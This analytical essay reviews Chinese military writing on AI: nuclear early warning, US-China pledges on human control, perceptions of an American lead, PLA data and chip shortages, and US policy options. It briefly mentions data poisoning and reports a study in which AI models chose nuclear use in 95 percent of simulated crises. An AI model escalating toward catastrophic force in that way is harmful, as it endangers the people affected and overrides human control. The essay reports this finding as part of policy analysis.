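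The hope that AI could steady nuclear relations dates back to at least 2018. Chen and Zhu, despite their fears, argued that year that better reconnaissance could give governments credible information about each other when trust is low. In 2022, a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could also make early warning more reliable and help check compliance with arms control agreements. But the same satellite analysis that can reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack can also show it where the rival's launchers are.

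The dangers Jiang lists include false information and data poisoning, in which an opponent corrupts the data an AI system learns from. Richter adds two more from the Chinese literature: fake videos of leaders and a shortage of good training data. The shortage is hard to fix because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack that a program could learn from. Jiang also mentions a King's College London study in which AI models tended to use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. That result is alarming, but playing a leader in a game is very different from classifying radar signals. Yuan writes that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI and want humans to keep a central role in nuclear command.

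Chinese engineers seem more optimistic about false alarms. The US military requires two different kinds of sensor, mainly infrared satellites and radar, to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a given day, and their errors are independent, the chance that both raise one on the same day is one in a million. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) think China probably lacks such a rule, although it has both kinds of sensor.

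PLA researchers have instead worked on fusing the data, often with machine learning, into a single assessment. If the satellite data put the chance of a real attack at 99 percent and the radar data are too poor to point either way, a program that combines them correctly will still report 99 percent. An officer who sees only that figure may not realise that it depends on one sensor, whereas a rule requiring two confirmations would have stopped the process.

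Richter and Tom can't be sure how the PLA would handle a warning, because the procedures are secret and their evidence comes largely from technical papers. But other signs also suggest that the PLA puts speed first. They cite an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, and the case of a Rocket Force research official who received praise for removing security measures that slowed command. On the other hand, a 2021 article in the PLA's newspaper argued against automatic retaliation, citing the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system.

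Automatic retaliation is also the danger the two governments have addressed most clearly. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point.

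The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. A leader who receives the 99 percent verdict and orders a launch has formally kept human control. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises a related worry, that commanders under pressure may choose from a list of options an algorithm has written.

China has since used less specific language. In a November 2025 white paper, its government called for human control over all "relevant weapons systems" but, as Saalman points out, did not single out nuclear ones. She also finds China's definition of human control unclear. In May 2026, Jiang urged both countries to reaffirm the principle, discuss what each means by it, and explore a promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems.

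Some of this has begun. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As Bessent describes it, this agreement covers more decisions than the Lima one, but being "involved" in a decision is a weaker condition than controlling it. Neither government has explained how the arrangement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

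## The view that China is behind, and the advice drawn from it

The experts feared American AI partly because they believed the United States was well ahead. Fedasiuk thought the United States probably led, but he also thought the experts exaggerated what American systems could do. According to CSET, the experts sometimes cited outdated or inaccurate projections of US investment and of how US forces would use intelligentized weapons.

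### The missile gap

A sentence published in the Chinese magazine *Military Digest* in 2020 shows how such errors can arise. According to it, in 2016 the US military proposed the Third Offset, a strategy for using new technology to keep its advantage over China and Russia, and released a national plan for AI research and a roadmap for unmanned systems covering 2009 to 2034. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, quotes the sentence as typical. But the US defence secretary had announced the strategy in 2014, the research plan came from the White House, and the Pentagon had published the roadmap in 2009. The roadmap also describes what planners hoped to have over 25 years, so anyone who reads it as a list of existing weapons will credit the United States with some that nobody has built.

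Dahm noticed something similar in the Chinese military press. Its writers cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as evidence that the US military wanted to dominate AI. Congress had created the commission to advise on what the country should do. The writers also thought China was losing to Russia, and quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will "rule the world". Russia's AI industry is small, so they were probably giving too much weight to foreign leaders' statements.

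Fedasiuk compares the Chinese discussions to American fears of a "missile gap" during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range nuclear missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, far fewer than earlier forecasts. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly out of fear of the gap, and the Soviet Union built up its own force.

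The comparison is imperfect because the Americans were wrong about who was ahead, while the Chinese experts may have been wrong only about the size of the gap. But that kind of mistake can also drive an arms race. Suppose country A has 100 missiles, country B has 60, and each wants only to match the other. If both count correctly, B builds up to 100 and both can stop. If each overestimates the other by 20 percent, B builds up to 120, A responds with 144, B with 173, and A with 207, more than double its original force.

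Washington reacts to Beijing in much the same way. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the US military aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, which officials described as an attempt to counter China's larger numbers. A Hoover Institution essay also describes each country's perceptions of the other's progress as a key influence on its AI policy.

Fedasiuk checked the experts' claims against open sources, so an expert who seems to overrate US missiles could still be right if the United States has a secret weapon. That possibility doesn't help an expert who relies on an old forecast of a public budget.

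### What holds the PLA back

Fedasiuk also found that Chinese machine learning engineers were struggling to build and deploy AI for the PLA. They lacked data and advanced chips, and too few PLA personnel had the necessary technical literacy or security clearances.

These shortages make each other worse. Training a program to recognise submarines by their sound, for example, requires recordings that navies keep secret. Engineers without a clearance can't use the recordings, and the sonar officers who can may not know how to train the program.

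Chips matter both for training an AI system and for running it. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres a second, so if its chip needs half a second to analyse an image, the missile travels 125 metres before the result is ready. A chip ten times as fast reduces this to 12.5 metres, which leaves more time to correct course.

According to CSET, the engineers also worried that Chinese advances could spread abroad, and had taken steps to secure information and keep technology from reaching the United States. A country that trails overall can still have something worth hiding. For instance, an opponent who obtained a copy of a Chinese ship classifier could calculate how to fool it. However, tighter secrecy also means fewer engineers can see the data.

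### Whether the experts changed their minds

Three later surveys let readers check whether these views lasted: Bresnick's 2024 study of China's "roadblocks", the Lancaster study, and *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues from the American research organisation RAND.

| Survey | Articles | Published | How the researchers chose them |
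|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk's brief | 58 | 2016–2020 | Articles on AI and future weapons by officers, defence engineers and academics |
| Bresnick | 130, of which 59 examined closely | 2020–2022 | Database search pairing AI terms with weapons, deterrence and strategic stability |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 | 1988–2022 | Articles in the same database with "intelligent" and "military" in the title |
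| Wang and colleagues | More than 100, including news | January 2024–July 2025 | 16 journals that publish PLA-affiliated researchers, plus official media |

The belief in an American lead lasted until 2022. Most of the experts in Bresnick's 59 articles thought the United States was ahead. Authors from Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. He chose the 59 articles because they discussed barriers to military AI, so they are probably gloomier than the other 71. He also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. This is reasonable, but an engineer may recommend better sensors even when the existing ones are good.

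The Lancaster study found considerable admiration for American AI, and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. Ninety of its 140 articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. Some of the quotations show that the writers felt behind, though the counts alone do not. The oldest article, from 1988, called for "some sense of urgency" about American decision support software. In 2016, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University argued that China could close a gap in mechanization by updating its equipment, but that a country left behind in intelligentization "may never catch up", because a war might come first.

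Hu's warning and Liu Guozhi's hope of overtaking competitors on the curve are both reasons to hurry, though they seem to contradict each other. Many writers combined them. The experts in Bresnick's study thought China was behind but that AI offered a chance to leapfrog the United States. According to a summary of Kania's 2017 research from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, the PLA saw itself as close to catching up in AI while fearing a "generational gap" between the two militaries.

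By 2025, at least one author was using the phrase "generational gap" with more confidence. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote on a Party website that the PLA's strategy was to create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries", this time with China ahead. One professor's statement is weak evidence that Chinese military writers in general had become more confident. Wang and colleagues also describe a Chinese hope of leapfrogging the United States, but they don't report how many authors thought the United States was still ahead.

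Whether China was behind depends on what is compared. Fedasiuk (2021) pointed out in the online magazine *Breaking Defense* that an AI system had reportedly beaten one of the PLA's top fighter pilots in a simulated dogfight in 2021, only months after the US military reached the same milestone. But Lee reports in *Overtaking on the Curve?* that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones thought the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI. Wang and colleagues add that China is a global leader in making cheap drones, and cite RAND research suggesting that AI could make quantity more valuable than quality. If that is right, China could have an advantage in a war of drone swarms even if it is behind in chips.

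### Which obstacles remained

The shortage of data is the best-supported obstacle. Writers in Bresnick's study point out that China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and that exercises are less intense than combat. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some military data exists only on paper. Even a war would not fully solve the problem, because deception and confusion make sensor data hard to label. For example, an image of a burning tank is poor training data if nobody knows whether the tank was a decoy.

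The articles from 2024 and 2025 still describe data as scarce, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. The researchers in RAND's sample propose creating synthetic data in simulations and designing algorithms that can learn from few examples. Synthetic data may help train a program, but it can't include anything the simulation's designers didn't imagine.

Concern about technical literacy also persisted. Bresnick came across workforce problems but left them out of his study. Wang and colleagues found proposals for standard AI courses and for temporarily transferring PLA personnel to major national construction projects to learn to work with AI. In a later article, *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick still thought it unclear whether the PLA had the workforce to create world-class systems, and added that its centralized decision-making might limit its use of decision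 support. None of the later surveys discusses security clearances.

Chinese authors' views on chips are harder to determine. Only a few of the articles in Bresnick's sample discuss the need for domestic semiconductors, and he notes that nearly all of his sample was published before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. The articles in RAND's sample are more recent, but chips are not among the main problems that Wang and colleagues describe. Chinese authors may avoid advertising a shortage that the United States is trying to create. Many of the systems they write about may also be small enough to run on ordinary chips.

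Bresnick's experts name further obstacles, including poor sensors, fragile communications, and weak standards and testing. Testing is harder for a large combat system than for a single drone. If a system has 20 parts that each work 99 percent of the time, fail independently and are all essential, the whole system works only about 82 percent of the time. The experts want manufacturers to test each part first and then the whole system, but some point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face in war.

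The US military faces many of the same obstacles as China's, so a list of them doesn't prove that China is behind. Bresnick notes that both countries seem to have difficulty making AI trustworthy, managing their data and protecting their networks. But he considers problems with combat data, sensors, standards and testing especially relevant to China.

The surveys differ most on escalation. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites worried that AI could damage strategic stability, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation in PLA publications. But Bresnick searched for articles about deterrence and strategic stability, while many of the journals in Wang and colleagues' RAND study have titles like *Tactical Missile Technology*. An engineer writing there about guidance algorithms has little reason to discuss nuclear crises. The difference probably reflects where the researchers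 looked more than any change in Chinese thinking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may discuss escalation in classified journals or leave it to civilians.

Some articles may also appear in more than one survey, because the Lancaster sample covers every year in Fedasiuk's and Bresnick's samples. None of the later researchers systematically compared Chinese claims about US systems with public reporting, so Fedasiuk's finding that the experts overestimated American capabilities still depends on his 58 articles.

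### Fedasiuk's advice to Washington

Fedasiuk recommends restricting the PLA's access to data, personnel and advanced semiconductors to preserve the American lead. He also wants US military leaders to avoid an arms race by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of a new system before they build it. His example is software that would autonomously track China's mobile missile launchers and could therefore threaten China's ability to retaliate.

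He also wants the United States to reduce the risk of escalation through negotiations and confidence-building measures, such as warning a rival before a weapons test. The negotiations could lead to bans on certain autonomous weapons or uses of AI, but he would keep them separate from efforts to limit China's nuclear arsenal. This seems sensible, since a dispute over warheads could otherwise block an agreement on drones.

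The proposal to restrict chips already had support in Congress. The Dispatch reported, in the same issue that reviewed the brief, that Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, had worked with CSET and another think tank on a plan that they said would cut off China's access to AI chips.

The U.S. government has more power over the PLA's shortage of chips than over its other shortages. It can keep Chinese engineers out of American laboratories, but it can't stop the PLA from recording its own exercises or teaching its officers statistics.

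Even chip controls may do little to stop small military projects. The average listed price of a 2020 AI contract was about $240,000, enough to buy eight advanced chips if each cost $30,000. A thousand projects of that size would need at most 8,000 chips, few enough for smugglers or middlemen to supply. Controls would do more to slow the training of very large models, which can require tens of thousands of chips. CSET notes that Fedasiuk's follow-up study of PLA contracts also highlighted gaps in US export controls.

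Restrictions could also encourage the arms race that Fedasiuk wants to avoid. The experts in his brief already cited the gap with the United States as a reason to spend more, and a chip ban strengthens their argument. In an article that Bresnick read, the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance expected it to become "impossible" for Chinese companies to obtain cutting-edge technology from developed countries. He therefore wanted the state to fund domestic producers of semiconductors and other sensor materials. The Lancaster study argues that American talk of an AI race motivated the chip restrictions and accelerated the race itself.

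A weaker AI system may also be more dangerous. A shortage of computing power reduces the risk of a false alarm if it stops the PLA from deploying a program that detects missile attacks, but increases that risk if the PLA deploys the program anyway with less training and testing.

The best argument for combining restriction with restraint is that a secure lead gives the United States time. A government that thinks its rival is six months behind will be tempted to use a new weapon before engineers have finished testing it. With a three-year lead, it can wait for the tests and give up the software that tracks missile launchers. China could then keep its ability to retaliate, even if its conventional weapons remained behind. The United States combined the two policies during the Cold War. It and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc for most of that period, but it also agreed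 with Moscow to set up a hotline in 1963 and to limit missiles in 1972.

However, restraint reassures a rival only if the rival can see it, and restraint in software is hard to see. If Chinese experts rely on old American plans, they may also keep citing a programme for years after the Pentagon has cancelled it. Washington would therefore have to announce its restraint and find some way to prove it. Chinese planners would still have trouble telling whether the United States wanted its lead so that it could be careful or so that it could win. Fedasiuk himself considers it unclear whether China would hold back in response.

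The United States has not kept the best chips out of Chinese military research. By October 2025, Chinese defence contractors were advertising their use of Huawei's processors, but hardware from the American company Nvidia still appeared frequently, according to the Taipei Times. The United States loosened its restrictions two months later, when Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

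Talks on military AI have moved slowly. Bresnick considered the first US-Chinese government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, a step in the right direction, although they revealed tensions. He thought binding military agreements would be difficult and suggested discussing standards for testing military systems and limits on AI in nuclear command. Wang and colleagues see the PLA's silence on escalation as a possible subject for unofficial dialogue. In autumn 2026, China and the United States reached two agreements, one on AI incidents and one on human involvement in military decisions. As announced, neither bans a weapon or requires either country to give up a capability.
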